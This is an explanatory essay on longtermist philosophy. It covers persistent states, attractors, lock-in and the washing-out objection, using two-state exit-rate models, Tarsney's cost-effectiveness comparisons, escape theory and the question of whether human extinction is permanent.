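# Attractor states, absorbing states and lock-in: how present actions could predictably shape the far future

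## The fading of influence, and the reply from persistent states

In the philosophy of the long-run future, a persistent state is a condition of the world that, once reached, tends to last for an extremely long time. Human extinction is the standard example, and a civilisation whose values and institutions no longer change would be another. The idea matters to longtermism, the view that people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Most actions seem to make no predictable difference to the world a thousand years later. If that were true of every action, longtermism would have no practical implications. The usual reply is that an action whose direct effects last a few decades could still matter for an extremely long time if, during those decades, it changes the odds of the world settling into one persistent state rather than another. Writers also use the terms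 attractor, absorbing state and lock-in, though not always with the same meanings.

### Why a large future is not enough

The longtermist argument starts from the expected number of future people. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) put this number at 10²⁴ or more, counting any descendants of comparable moral status, including digital ones. They also make the argument with a figure of 10¹⁴, which excludes space settlement and digital minds. They define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now.

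Yet a large future gives nobody a reason to pick one option over another if it would go equally well either way. What counts is the difference that the choice makes. Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* contains a simple formula for it. Let t be the length of the near future and T the length of the whole future. Let ΔS be the average difference in expected value between two actions over the near future, per unit of time, and ΔL the same average for everything afterwards. The total difference between the actions is then

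t · ΔS + (T − t) · ΔL

T − t is so long that the far-future term can dominate even when ΔL is tiny. The draft assumes a 1% chance that civilisation lasts a billion years at today's population, which gives an expected length of about ten million years, or 100,000 centuries. If the near future lasts one century, the far-future term is larger whenever ΔL exceeds roughly a hundred-thousandth of ΔS.

ΔL is an average over ten million years, and a difference that dies out early adds nothing in most of those years, so the bar is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the expected difference halves every century. Then its total effect after the first hundred years almost exactly equals its effect during them, whether civilisation lasts ten thousand years or a billion. If the difference shrinks faster than that, the first century matters more than all later centuries combined. But if the number of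 people affected doubles each century, that growth cancels the halving. The importance of the far future therefore depends on whether the number of people affected grows faster than the expected difference shrinks.

Greaves and MacAskill call the pessimistic answer the washing-out hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the expected difference in value between actions decays over time, so fast that near-future effects usually contribute most. In the 2019 draft, they regard the hypothesis as the most serious objection to their view and grant that it is true of trivial decisions, such as whether to click one's fingers.

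In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines a $100,000 donation with a 50% chance of still doing the intended kind of good after a century, and the same chance again in every century after that. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the chance that the good lasts that long is one in 2 to the power of ten million, a number with about three million digits. No estimate of the future population is nearly large enough to offset such small odds.

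### Actual effects and expected effects

Washing out is probably false as a claim about what actually happens. Someone who crosses the road a minute late delays a driver, who gets home at a different time, and sooner or later some couple conceives a different child, whose descendants would not otherwise have existed. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that the actual long-run effects of even trivial acts almost certainly outweigh the short-run ones. Thorstad is more guarded in *The scope of longtermism*, because changing who exists need not change how good the future is.

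The disagreement hardly matters for decisions. Nobody standing at the kerb can tell whether the delay will lead to a peacemaker or a tyrant, or has reason to think one likelier than the other. The possibilities therefore cancel, and the expected difference in value between the two histories stays at about zero even as the histories grow further apart. Philosophers call a judgement by actual results ex post and a judgement by what the agent could foresee ex ante. Longtermism is advice to people who have to choose beforehand, so only the ex ante version of the hypothesis threatens it.

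An expected difference can come out small in two ways, which Thorstad treats separately. In rapid diminution, the chance of a large effect falls off faster than the size of the effect grows. If an action's long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of an effect above fifty lives is less than one in a million, and astronomically large effects add next to nothing to the sum. In cancellation, large effects may be quite likely, but good and bad ones are about equally so. A careless driver might hit the future founder of a world government, or might hit her chief opponent. (Thorstad reserves "washing out" for cancellation alone. Schwitzgebel's "washout" is broader than either and also takes in cluelessness, the inability to tell which actions do long-run good.)

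The evidence for rapid diminution comes from persistence studies, a branch of social science that looks for historical events with lasting effects and has found surprisingly few. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, economists found no significant difference between the most and least damaged areas in population, poverty or consumption, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Among the apparent exceptions, the African slave trade may have lowered trust in the worst-hit regions to this day, and the plough may have shaped the division of labour between men and women. Thorstad answers that such findings are rare and disputed, and that most of the events behind them had short-run effects about as important as their long-run ones.

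These studies are decent evidence about ordinary actions but weaker evidence about the course of the whole world. They compare hard-hit places with lightly hit ones, so an event that shifted every place at once would not show up in the comparison. Thorstad concedes something close to this when he notes that the atomic bombings also ended a major war.

For cancellation, the case rests on ignorance. The Roman sack of Carthage plainly changed the course of Western civilisation, and even now it is hard to say whether for better or worse. Thorstad borrows a model from the economists Gabaix and Laibson to show how poor foresight shrinks an expected difference even when the forecast is favourable. Someone who starts with no idea whether an action is good or bad gives its value a bell curve centred on zero, with variance P. A forecast of size s then arrives, with an error of variance E. The value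 to expect afterwards is D · s, where

D = 1 / (1 + E/P)

If the error variance is 99 times P, then D is one hundredth, and a forecast of a thousand lives saved justifies expecting ten. Errors presumably grow as forecasts extend further into the future, which drives D towards zero.

Schwitzgebel also argues that if the universe goes on for ever, each act may have infinitely many good and infinitely many bad effects, which would make the expected difference between two acts undefined rather than small. This is a problem for any expected-value reasoning that sets no time limit, regardless of one's view of persistent states.

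### The recipe for lasting influence

Greaves and MacAskill reply by describing an abstract structure in which influence would not fade, rather than by claiming unusual foresight. They then argue that the real world contains instances of this structure.

Let S be the space of all possible states of the world at a single moment, specified in complete detail. The history of the universe is a path through S. A persistent state is a subset A of S such that, if the world is in A, the expected time it stays there is extremely long, given how the universe works. Because A contains many states, the world can change a great deal while remaining inside it. For example, "humans exist" is a set of this kind, and empires can rise and fall without the path leaving it.

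An action then has lasting expected influence if:

1. there are at least two persistent states;
2. they differ significantly in value;
3. the world is not yet in any of them;
4. it might settle into one of them in the foreseeable future;
5. something that people can do now changes the probability of its ending up in a better one rather than a worse one.

Suppose an action shifts a probability of δ from the worse state to the better, and the better state is worth v more per century. Once the world has settled, the expected difference is δ · v in every century for as long as the states last, so even a tiny δ can matter a lot. On the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives in expectation. Forecasters need only foresee which state the world will enter and know that it will stay there, without predicting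 the year one million in detail.

If any of these conditions fails, the influence fades again. If the world won't settle into a state for ten thousand years, the action's effects have to avoid washing out for that long before they can affect which state it settles into. If nobody can tell which state is better, the expected value of v is zero, even though the real gap may be enormous. Arguments from cluelessness apply in this second case.

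The leading example also fits the third condition poorly. Greaves and MacAskill count both extinction and the existence of humanity as persistent states, and the world is already in the second. The natural fix is to require only that the choice between the states is still open. But then much depends on how persistent the present state is, because saving humanity this century achieves little if it dies out in the next.

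The 2019 draft describes "attractor states", in which the world "tends to remain" once it has entered them, while the 2021 paper defines persistent states in terms of expected time. A state can meet the later definition without meeting the earlier one. Suppose the world leaves a state within a year 99 times out of 100, and otherwise stays in it for a billion years. The state's expected duration is about ten million years, so it counts as persistent, even though the world does not tend to remain in it. The claim about the world settling soon is also weaker in the 2021 paper, where it "might" happen, than in the draft, where it is "fairly likely".

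The reasoning is older than either version. Greaves and MacAskill trace it to Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being) implies maximising the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) sorted long-run scenarios into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. If collapses recur for ever, the cycle persists but the state of the world keeps changing. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, worked from broader moral assumptions than Bostrom's 2003 argument and widened the target from space settlement to the general trajectory along which humanity's descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years.

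### Attractors, absorbing states and holes in a putting green

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) illustrate persistence with a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green. The ball rolls back and forth on the turf, but if it drops into a hole it stays there, so being in the hole is a persistent state.

If the green slopes down towards the hole from several metres around, the hole is also an attractor, a state towards which the ball moves from a range of starting points. The sloping ground is its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the ball ends up in that hole. A hole on top of a mound is not an attractor, because the slopes lead away from it, but a ball that a freak gust drops into it will stay there. The ball keeps rolling into a shallow dip, which makes the dip an attractor, but the wind keeps blowing the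 ball out again.

An absorbing state is the limiting case of a persistent state. Its exit rate (the probability per unit of time of leaving) is exactly zero, so a system that enters it never leaves.

"Persistent state" is therefore the better name for what the recipe requires. Even the 2019 definition of an attractor state covered only what happens after entry, so the hole on the mound would have qualified. Basins matter instead because they affect whether a small push can change where the ball ends up. It can near the ridge between two basins, but not in the middle of a wide one.

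### When every path leads to the same place

Now suppose the whole green is one bowl with a single hole at the bottom. The player has no influence over where the ball finishes, however deep the hole is. Persistence can make an influence last only if there was an influence in the first place, which requires the outcome to be contingent, meaning that it would not have happened anyway.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list several views on which the long-run future has a single ending that is more or less fixed already. Humanity may be almost certain to die out within a million years, Darwinian pressure may turn intelligent life into a maximally efficient reproducer whatever anyone does now, or moral reflection may lead every civilisation to the same goal. The opposite view is that the future will never become predictable at all, which is the most extreme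 form of washing out. They argue for a position in between, that many features of society could become stable for millions or trillions of years, but in many different forms, so early events decide which. They accept that one could reasonably argue for any of the single-ending views as the probable one.

Even if every path leads to the same final condition, present actions can still affect when it arrives. Greaves and MacAskill estimated the value of making it arrive sooner. Advancing progress by one year adds a year in the final condition and removes a year in today's, so the gain is the difference in value between those two years. If value levels off at something modest, the gain is modest. If the final condition is 10¹⁷ people spread across the Milky Way, with lives ten times as good as today's, one extra year of it has more than a hundred thousand times the value of the whole lives of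 everyone now alive. But if faster progress also brings the eventual end forward by a year, the final condition lasts no longer, and the only effect is to lose a year near the start.

History so far looks more like constant change than like settling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that past change is poor evidence of future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest in one slot. The analogy illustrates his point about settling, but it also shows that settling alone doesn't mean anyone can influence the outcome, since an honest player can't shift the odds among the wheel's many slots.

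His earlier image, from the book *What We Owe the Future*, assumes that people can steer society. It compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot and which might later cool and set. The Crooked Timber blog post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three claims behind the image, that society is relatively plastic at present, that people can shape future values, and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". The post calls all three contentious, which is reasonable because an image cannot establish any of them.

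### What "lock-in" means

Most writers call the setting of the glass "lock-in", but they define the term differently. Their definitions differ on two awkward cases: a ruler who has complete power to change society but never will, and a society trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by which aspects of the future become locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. He says lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". On a strict reading of this definition, a society is not locked in if its ruler could change everything with one order, even if the subjects can change nothing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject the definition because it depends on deciding which agents count and what options they have, which is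 especially hard when someone has designed the agents to dislike certain changes. Ord seems to intend a wider meaning, since one of his categories, according to the survey *What is lock-in* from the group Formation Research, is the "desired dystopia", which lasts because its people mistakenly want it and not because they lack the means to leave. His definition applies more easily to a cycle of boom and bust, because if no one can break the cycle, the cycle itself is the aspect that is almost impossible to change.

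Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by probability rather than ability. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Global value lock-in is the special case in which the feature is the values that powerful actors hold. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, though processes like the weather would remain random to that observer. Under this definition the immovable ruler counts as lock-in, because the observer would confidently predict no change. Boom and bust also counts if the feature is the cycle itself, because the observer can predict that the cycle will still be running in the year 50,000, though not whether that year will be a boom.

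The drawback, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge, is that quite different societies can both count as stable. One might have a ruler who rashly froze it around a first guess. Another might consist of thoughtful people who have reflected for centuries and remain willing to listen, but are by now unlikely to change their minds. The difference matters morally, since few people would mind the second kind of stability as much as the first.

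*What is lock-in* uses a simpler definition, which equates lock-in with stability. A feature is locked in if it stays constant, within reasonable error bounds, for a long time. The ruler's society meets this definition. The boom-and-bust economy does not if the feature is wealth, unless the error bounds are so wide that almost anything would qualify. The definition also includes the pyramids of Giza, which the survey accepts as an example.

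MacAskill thinks the second of these approaches, the fall in uncertainty, the best definition available, and still prefers not to build on the word. There is no sharp line between "notable" uncertainty and the ordinary kind, so lock-in is only a large amount of something that comes in degrees. His own term is persistent path-dependence, and an effect has to meet three conditions to qualify:

- it could easily not have occurred, had history gone differently;
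- it lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long;
- it changes the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

Whether or not the ruler could change course, the ruler qualifies if someone with other aims might easily have taken power instead and the expected value of the future differs as a result. The boom-and-bust society qualifies if it might have escaped the cycle and its ups and downs are worse on average than the alternative. MacAskill adds a case in which hardly any feature stays the same. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrived, the form of government might change drastically over time in both cases, but which country won could still affect the expected value of the far future.

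*Past and future trajectory changes* applies a similar test, requiring a change to be sticky, morally significant and not inevitable. It excludes bringing about something that would have happened a little later anyway. MacAskill's standard for duration is stricter than it may sound, because it is relative to how long the civilisation lasts. A dynasty of ten thousand years falls far short of it in a civilisation that lasts a billion years.

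MacAskill's conditions include the different possible histories, the long duration and the difference in value from the recipe for lasting influence, but not its final condition, that someone can deliberately shift the odds. An asteroid that narrowly missed the Earth before humans evolved could have met all three of his conditions, even though nobody influenced its path.

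## How long an influence lasts when states can be left

Most of the states that longtermists hope to reach probably have a small chance of ending each year. In that case, how long an influence lasts depends on the exit rates of the better and worse states together.

### The less stable state sets the limit

Suppose the world is always in one of two states, a better one, S, and a worse one, not-S. It leaves S at a rate of a per year and returns from not-S at a rate of b per year. If x is the probability that the world is in S at time t, then

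dx/dt = −a · x + b · (1 − x)

Now compare two actions, one of which makes S likelier by p at the start, and let g be the gap between the two probabilities. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the lone b and leaves dg/dt = −(a + b) · g, so the gap shrinks exponentially:

g(t) = p · e^(−(a+b)t)

If S is better than not-S by v per year, the gap adds up over all future time to a total value of

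p · v / (a + b)

That is the same total as a gap of p that stays at full size for 1/(a + b) years and then vanishes.

How long the influence lasts depends on the sum of the two rates, because either kind of event ends it. Suppose two copies of the world go through the same events, but one starts in S and the other in not-S. A disaster that ends S leaves both copies in not-S, and a recovery that restores S leaves both in S. After the first such event the copies always agree, so it no longer matters where each began.

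Suppose the yearly chance of leaving the better state, S, is a = 1 in 10,000, and the yearly chance of leaving the worse state, not-S, is b = 1 in 100 million. A stay in the worse state then lasts 100 million years on average, but the influence lasts only 9,999 years on average and falls by half in about 6,900. Making the worse state permanent would add one year to the influence's average duration, while making S as stable as not-S would raise it to 50 million years.

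The return rate b is easy to overlook in discussions of making good things last. A reform might never be repealed, but if other people would have enacted it within a century or so anyway, b is about 1 in 100 a year and the influence lasts about a century. Contingency therefore enters the formula as a rate. Schwitzgebel's donation, whose chance of still doing good halves every century, has a combined rate of 0.69% a year, so its influence lasts about 144 years.

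### One absorbing state is not enough

If nothing can ever follow extinction, b is zero and extinction is an absorbing state. The formula becomes p · v / a, which is still finite. Extinction is then inevitable and can only be delayed, though the delay may be worth a great deal. With an extinction rate of one in a million per year, saving civilisation today extends its life by a million years on average. But the chance that it still exists after ten million years is below 1 in 20,000, and no present action can change the probability of any state of the world at that date by more than that.

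Permanent influence needs at least two absorbing states, and the world has to start outside both. Suppose, for illustration, that in each year of the present period the world has a 0.2% chance of extinction and a 0.8% chance of reaching permanent security. Whichever comes first is permanent, so the eventual chance of security is 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 80%. The period lasts a century on average.

Now let someone halve the extinction rate for ten years, after which it goes back to 0.2%:

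- The chance that the world settles during those ten years is 1 − e^(−0.09), about 8.6%. Eight ninths of that is security, which contributes 7.65 percentage points.
- The other 91.4% of the probability then faces the old rates, and 80% of it ends in security, which contributes 73.11 points.

The total is 80.8%, a permanent gain of about three quarters of a percentage point. The gain is smaller than the nearly 1% of cases in which the effort prevents extinction, because a fifth of those worlds die out later.

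The odds depend only on the ratio of the two rates. If both rates were twice as high, the chance of security would still be 80%, but the world would settle in half the time, leaving fewer years to act. At the original rates, the same ten-year effort, begun two centuries from now, would achieve about an eighth as much, because the world would probably have settled by then.

The influence is permanent only under the assumption that security can never be lost. If a secure civilisation instead had a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year, extinction would again be the only absorbing state. The same effort would then add about 7,700 expected years of secure civilisation, which is a large but temporary benefit.

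Moving the starting point can change the odds of each outcome by the same amount everywhere, or hardly at all. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011), a review of the mathematics of random escapes, describes a walker who steps left or right with equal probability until reaching one of two absorbing ends. The chance of finishing at a given end changes linearly with the starting point, so in a corridor 100 steps long, starting one step closer to an end raises the chance of finishing there by one percentage point. If the floor slopes down on either side of a ridge and the random jolts are weak, the walker almost always ends up on the side where it started.

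### Tarsney's four factors

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a two-state model of this kind to evaluate the case for longtermism. He considers "persistent-difference strategies", in which someone tries to bring about a state S, expecting the world to stay in S when it would otherwise have entered not-S and stayed there. The value of such a strategy depends on four factors.

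- **Importance:** at any given time, S is significantly better in expectation than not-S.
- **Tractability:** people can significantly raise the probability that the world is in S at some future time.
- **Persistence:** once the world is in S, it is unlikely to leave in any given year.
- **Complement persistence:** the same is true of not-S.

They correspond to v, p, a low a and a low b.

Tarsney concentrates on the last two because doubts about them count specifically against long-term projects. Doubts that well-meaning people can change much, or that apparent improvements make anyone happier, count equally against short-term charity. Tarsney called this version of the washing-out worry "Weak Attractors" in a 2019 draft of the paper.

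A lasting difference can also be unimportant. Anyone can make a difference that lasts a million years by burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, but it would be worthless. A more serious possibility is that civilisation survives but drifts between good and bad political systems or moral norms, so that the expected value of its survival is close to zero. Tarsney doubts this because the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly. This is a good reason to doubt that the value is exactly zero, but a weaker reason to doubt that it is much smaller than people assume.

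He also mentions an exception to this scheme. If the moral quality of a society follows an unbiased random walk, moving up or down with equal probability, then pushing it up one step raises its expected position by one step at every later date, even though the society never settles at any level. This holds only if the scale has no ends or its ends are absorbing. If the walk bounces back from a highest and a lowest level, the effect of the push fades like any other.

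In Tarsney's models, an influence ends when an "exogenous nullifying event" occurs. A negative event puts the world into not-S, as when a catastrophe destroys civilisation, and a positive event puts it into S, as when a new civilisation arises where the old one had died out. "Exogenous" means only that the events are independent of the choice under evaluation, so a self-destructive war counts. Either kind of event puts the two copies of the world in the same state, and Tarsney's rate r is the sum a + b.

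### Two models of the far future

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is to buy vitamin A supplements, which, at about $3,000 per life saved, yield 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, each equal to a year of life in full health). The other is to reduce existential risk, for example through research on pandemics. For this second option, S is the existence of an intelligent civilisation somewhere in the part of the universe people could reach. Tarsney counts only what happens in the far future, which begins 1,000 years from now.

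He deliberately picks a very low p. He supposes that if humanity devoted all its labour for the next thousand years to surviving that period, it could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, and two trillionths of one percentage point gives p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

In the steady-state model people never leave the solar system, and life on Earth goes on producing 6 billion QALYs a year for T = 500 million years, until the Sun may have made the planet uninhabitable. The expected value is

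p · v · (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

which is the two-state formula with an end date. Here p · v comes to 0.00012 QALYs a year, or about one hour of healthy life. At that pace the long-term option needs some 83 million years to catch up with the supplements, so it wins only if r is below about 0.000000012 per year. Even if no nullifying event ever happened, it would be only six times as good.

A stable civilisation would not be enough to meet this threshold. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth after human extinction may exceed it even before adding the chance of catastrophes.

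The cubic growth model assumes that people begin to settle other stars a thousand years from now and spread in all directions at a constant speed. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. The expected value is

p · ∫ (v_E + v_S · n(st)) · e^(−rt) dt

where v_E is the yearly value on Earth, v_S the yearly value per settled star, s the speed of settlement and n(st) the number of stars within reach by time t. Tarsney sets s at a tenth of the speed of light, v_E at the same 6 billion QALYs, and v_S at 300 million QALYs, for 300 million people per star with lives about as good as happy lives today. The integral runs for 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out, although the end date hardly affects the comparison. The long-term option now wins if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years.

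The same $1 million therefore needs a world about ten thousand times more stable if people stay at home. At a range of rates, Tarsney's expected values for the long-term option come out as follows, in multiples of the value of the supplements:

| Nullifying events per year | With space settlement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
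| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.45 billion | 0.12 |

Between the second and third rows, r falls by a factor of ten and the value with settlement rises by a factor of ten thousand. This is because the influence lasts ten times as long and the settled region has time to grow ten times as wide, so it contains a thousand times as many stars. Growth slows after about 1.3 million years, once settlers have filled the Milky Way, because stars are much scarcer beyond it.

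Both thresholds depend on the values assumed. If $1 million paid for a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk and the solar system came to support a hundred times today's value, the steady-state threshold would rise to 0.006 per year, which Tarsney thinks even a civilisation on one planet could meet. Both models also hold r constant. A falling rate would favour the long-term option, but whether the risk of extinction will fall is a separate question.

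If one nullifying event occurs per 100,000 years, the long-term option is easily the better one in the models, but 99% of its value arrives within about a million years. Tarsney suggests that people should perhaps be longtermists about thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions. He also expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions and values than for survival, since later generations can undo a reform, or bring it about themselves if nobody does so now.

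### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows r. Tarsney is fairly confident that it is below 1 in 100 per year and sees no clear reason to rule out 10⁻²⁰. It depends partly on how often alien civilisations arise, since they might fill the gap humanity left, and plausible estimates of that frequency span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

When r is uncertain, the expected duration of an influence is the average of the durations that the possible values of r imply. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The influence lasts 100 years in the first case and a million in the second, so its expected duration is about 500,000 years. Putting the average rate, about 1 in 200, into the formula would wrongly give 200 years. Nearly all the expected value comes from the low rate, even though the two rates are equally likely. In effect the rate falls over time, because a world that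 has gone a hundred thousand years without a nullifying event is almost certainly one where such events are rare.

Tarsney applies this reasoning using the lowest probabilities he considers reasonable. He argues that, to avoid overconfidence, we should give the cubic growth model at least a 1 in 1,000 chance and, if that model is right, give a rate of one in a million or lower at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. The combined probability is one in a million, which is enough to make the long-term option at least 47 times as good as the supplements. If he also allows a small probability that computers around each star could run enormous numbers of happy simulated minds, the long-term option becomes more than 100 billion times as good.

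Expected-value reasoning therefore favours the long-term option, but Tarsney is uneasy because the advantage may depend on a string of assumptions whose joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many philosophers distrust decisions that depend on such small probabilities. One reviewer of the paper suggested giving some of the optimistic assumptions a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would remove their contribution. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but admits that the evidence does not settle the question. On more generous estimates of p and the other quantities, the argument no longer depends on such tiny probabilities.

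The original reply to washing out was that some states are very persistent, but averaging over r supports only the weaker claim that nobody can rule this out. The weaker claim is enough for someone who maximises expected value, but not for someone who ignores remote possibilities.

### Escape from a noisy attractor

The theory of random escapes explains what could determine a and b, and why they might be extremely small.

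Imagine a ball in a valley. The slope pulls it towards the bottom while small random kicks push it about. Let H be the height of the lowest pass out of the valley, measured from the valley floor, and let ε be the strength of the noise. When the noise is weak, the average time before the ball escapes grows roughly as

e^(H/ε)

The mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell proved a general version of this around 1970. In Berglund's summary, the idea of the proof is to divide time into equal intervals and treat each as an attempt to escape. An attempt succeeds only if a long run of kicks happens to push the same way. The probability of that is tiny, about e^(−H/ε), so escape takes about e^(H/ε) attempts on average.

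With one attempt a year, the average wait is 22,000 years when H/ε = 10 and 485 million years when H/ε = 20. Doubling the barrier height H or halving the noise ε squares the wait. Moderate improvements in stability could therefore make a state last far longer, which is encouraging for anyone hoping for lasting influence.

Three more results in Berglund's review bear on the two-state formula:

- In the weak-noise limit, the chance that the ball stays for longer than s times the average wait approaches e^(−s). This is the pattern that a constant exit rate produces, so treating a and b as constants is reasonable as long as the landscape itself stays the same. A ball that has been in the valley for a very long time isn't "due" to leave.
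- When the ball does escape, it almost always goes over the lowest pass. Raising the other sides of the valley adds next to nothing to its stability.
- The theorem doesn't require a literal landscape. For systems without one, the height of the barrier gives way to the smallest total push against the system's own tendencies that would carry it out.

When there are two valleys, the depth of the shallower one below the pass between them determines how long an influence lasts. If their depths are 10 and 12 times the noise, again with one attempt a year, an influence lasts about 19,000 years. After that, the ball spends 88% of its time in the deeper valley, wherever it started. Halving the noise raises that share to 98% but makes the influence last 476 million years, so the eventual outcome is more one-sided but takes far longer to arrive.

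### Which convention wins in the very long run

Game theorists found the same pattern in models of social conventions. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models populations in which successful strategies spread but some players occasionally switch at random. A game can have several equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour where nobody gains by being the only one to change. Without random switches, the population can stay for ever in whichever equilibrium it reaches first. Random switches keep it moving between equilibria, but as they become rarer, it spends nearly all its time in the one that is hardest to upset.

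The state that is hardest to upset may not be the best one. Suppose ten people each decide whether to join a shared project. Joining pays 3 if the person's partner also joins and 0 otherwise, while working alone always pays 2. Everyone is better off if all join, but joining is worthwhile only when more than two thirds of the group do it. Each round, everyone chooses what would have paid best given the group's choices in the last round, but each person does the opposite by mistake 1% of the time. If all are joining, four simultaneous mistakes are enough to end cooperation, and this happens after about 500,000 rounds on average. Restoring cooperation takes seven simultaneous mistakes, which happens after about 860 billion rounds on average. In the very long run, the group works alone in all but a tiny fraction of rounds, however it began.

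The starting point eventually stops mattering and the worse arrangement prevails, which seems discouraging for a longtermist. But how long this takes depends heavily on the size of the group. With a hundred people, it takes 34 simultaneous mistakes to destroy cooperation, and the average wait is more than 10⁴¹ rounds. A society that started out cooperating would therefore still be cooperating at any date that anyone could care about.

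How long an early choice lasts can depend on who meets whom as well as on how attractive the alternatives are. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) makes this point about large populations. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines how people behave over any realistic period. If people interact only with a few neighbours, the behaviour that prevails in the long run may take over soon enough to matter, because a small cluster can switch to it and then win over the people next to it.

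Which convention wins in the long run also depends on how often people experiment or make mistakes under each one. If the ten people experiment ten times as often when they are working alone, they return to cooperation after about 110,000 rounds on average. This is less than the 500,000 rounds it takes for cooperation to break down, so cooperation wins. Societies differ in how much experimentation they allow, and a model with a single error rate leaves that out.

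### What nobody can measure for a civilisation

Escape theory is useful where scientists can write equations for the system. *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) extends the classical result from purely random noise to fast chaotic disturbances and applies it to a possible collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Oceanographers have equations for those currents, but there is no agreed list of variables for a civilisation, let alone equations for how they change.

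Rough estimates are not enough either, because the exponential relationship that makes long waits possible also magnifies errors. If the true ratio of barrier height to noise is 20 and an analyst estimates it at 24, the predicted wait is about 55 times too long. Even measuring a political system's stability to within 20% would be very difficult.

We can't read the exit rates directly from history either. If an institution has lasted 1,000 years, that is reasonable evidence against an exit rate above 0.3% a year, since at that rate it would have had only a 5% chance of lasting so long. But it barely helps us tell whether the rate is one in ten thousand a year or one in a hundred million. Distinguishing those would require observing one civilisation for many thousands of years, or many independent civilisations. People also tend to notice the institutions that survived, so even 0.3% is too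 low a limit for institutions of that kind in general.

The assumption of a fixed landscape may be the weakest part. People invent weapons, medicines and forms of government that change how hard a state is to leave, whereas a ball rolling around in a valley doesn't change the valley's shape. A constant exit rate estimated from the past could therefore be too high or too low for the future. The mathematics can show how low a and b would have to be, but whether any real state comes close depends on the details of that state. Those details are easiest to examine for extinction.

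## Whether extinction is permanent

Longtermists usually treat human extinction as an absorbing state. That treatment combines three separate claims:

- *Homo sapiens* never returns.
- No other species on Earth ever builds a technological civilisation.
- No civilisation from elsewhere ever settles our region of space.

Only the claim about *Homo sapiens* is close to certain. Evolution does not produce the same species twice, so humans could come back only if someone else recreated them, perhaps from preserved DNA. The other two claims depend on how often intelligent life arises and how far it spreads, and estimates of both vary by many orders of magnitude. These two claims matter because the usual case for preventing extinction compares a future full of people with an empty one, and a future without humans may not be empty.

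### How much a replacement would change

MacAskill gives rough numbers in his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence. If humans die out but most other mammals survive, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species will rebuild civilisation before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none does, or if all life on Earth dies, he puts the chance that aliens eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. The chance that the region stays empty after humans alone die out is therefore about 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If the replacements would be as good as a human civilisation, preventing such an extinction makes a long-run difference only in that quarter of cases, which lowers its value by about 75%.

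The inputs are easy to vary. Let e be the chance that another species on Earth rebuilds civilisation, a the chance that aliens settle the region if none does, and k the value of a replacement as a multiple of the value of a human civilisation. As a share of what it would be worth if nobody ever replaced us, preventing extinction is worth

1 − k · (e + (1 − e) · a)

| e | a | Replacements equally good | Half as good | Half as good again |
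|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 63% | −13% |
| 5% | 50% | 48% | 74% | 21% |
| 50% | 1% | 50% | 75% | 24% |
| 1% | 1% | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 1% | 51% | −49% |

A negative figure means that saving humanity would make the long-run future worse. With MacAskill's probabilities, the figure is negative if humanity's replacements would be more than a third better than we are.

His figure for re-evolution may be too high for the disasters people worry about most. In a footnote in *Better Futures*, Forethought's collected version of the essays, he adds that the most likely causes of human extinction would also seriously threaten Earth's long-term habitability. An asteroid large enough to kill every human would probably kill most other mammals too, though a virus that infects only humans would not.

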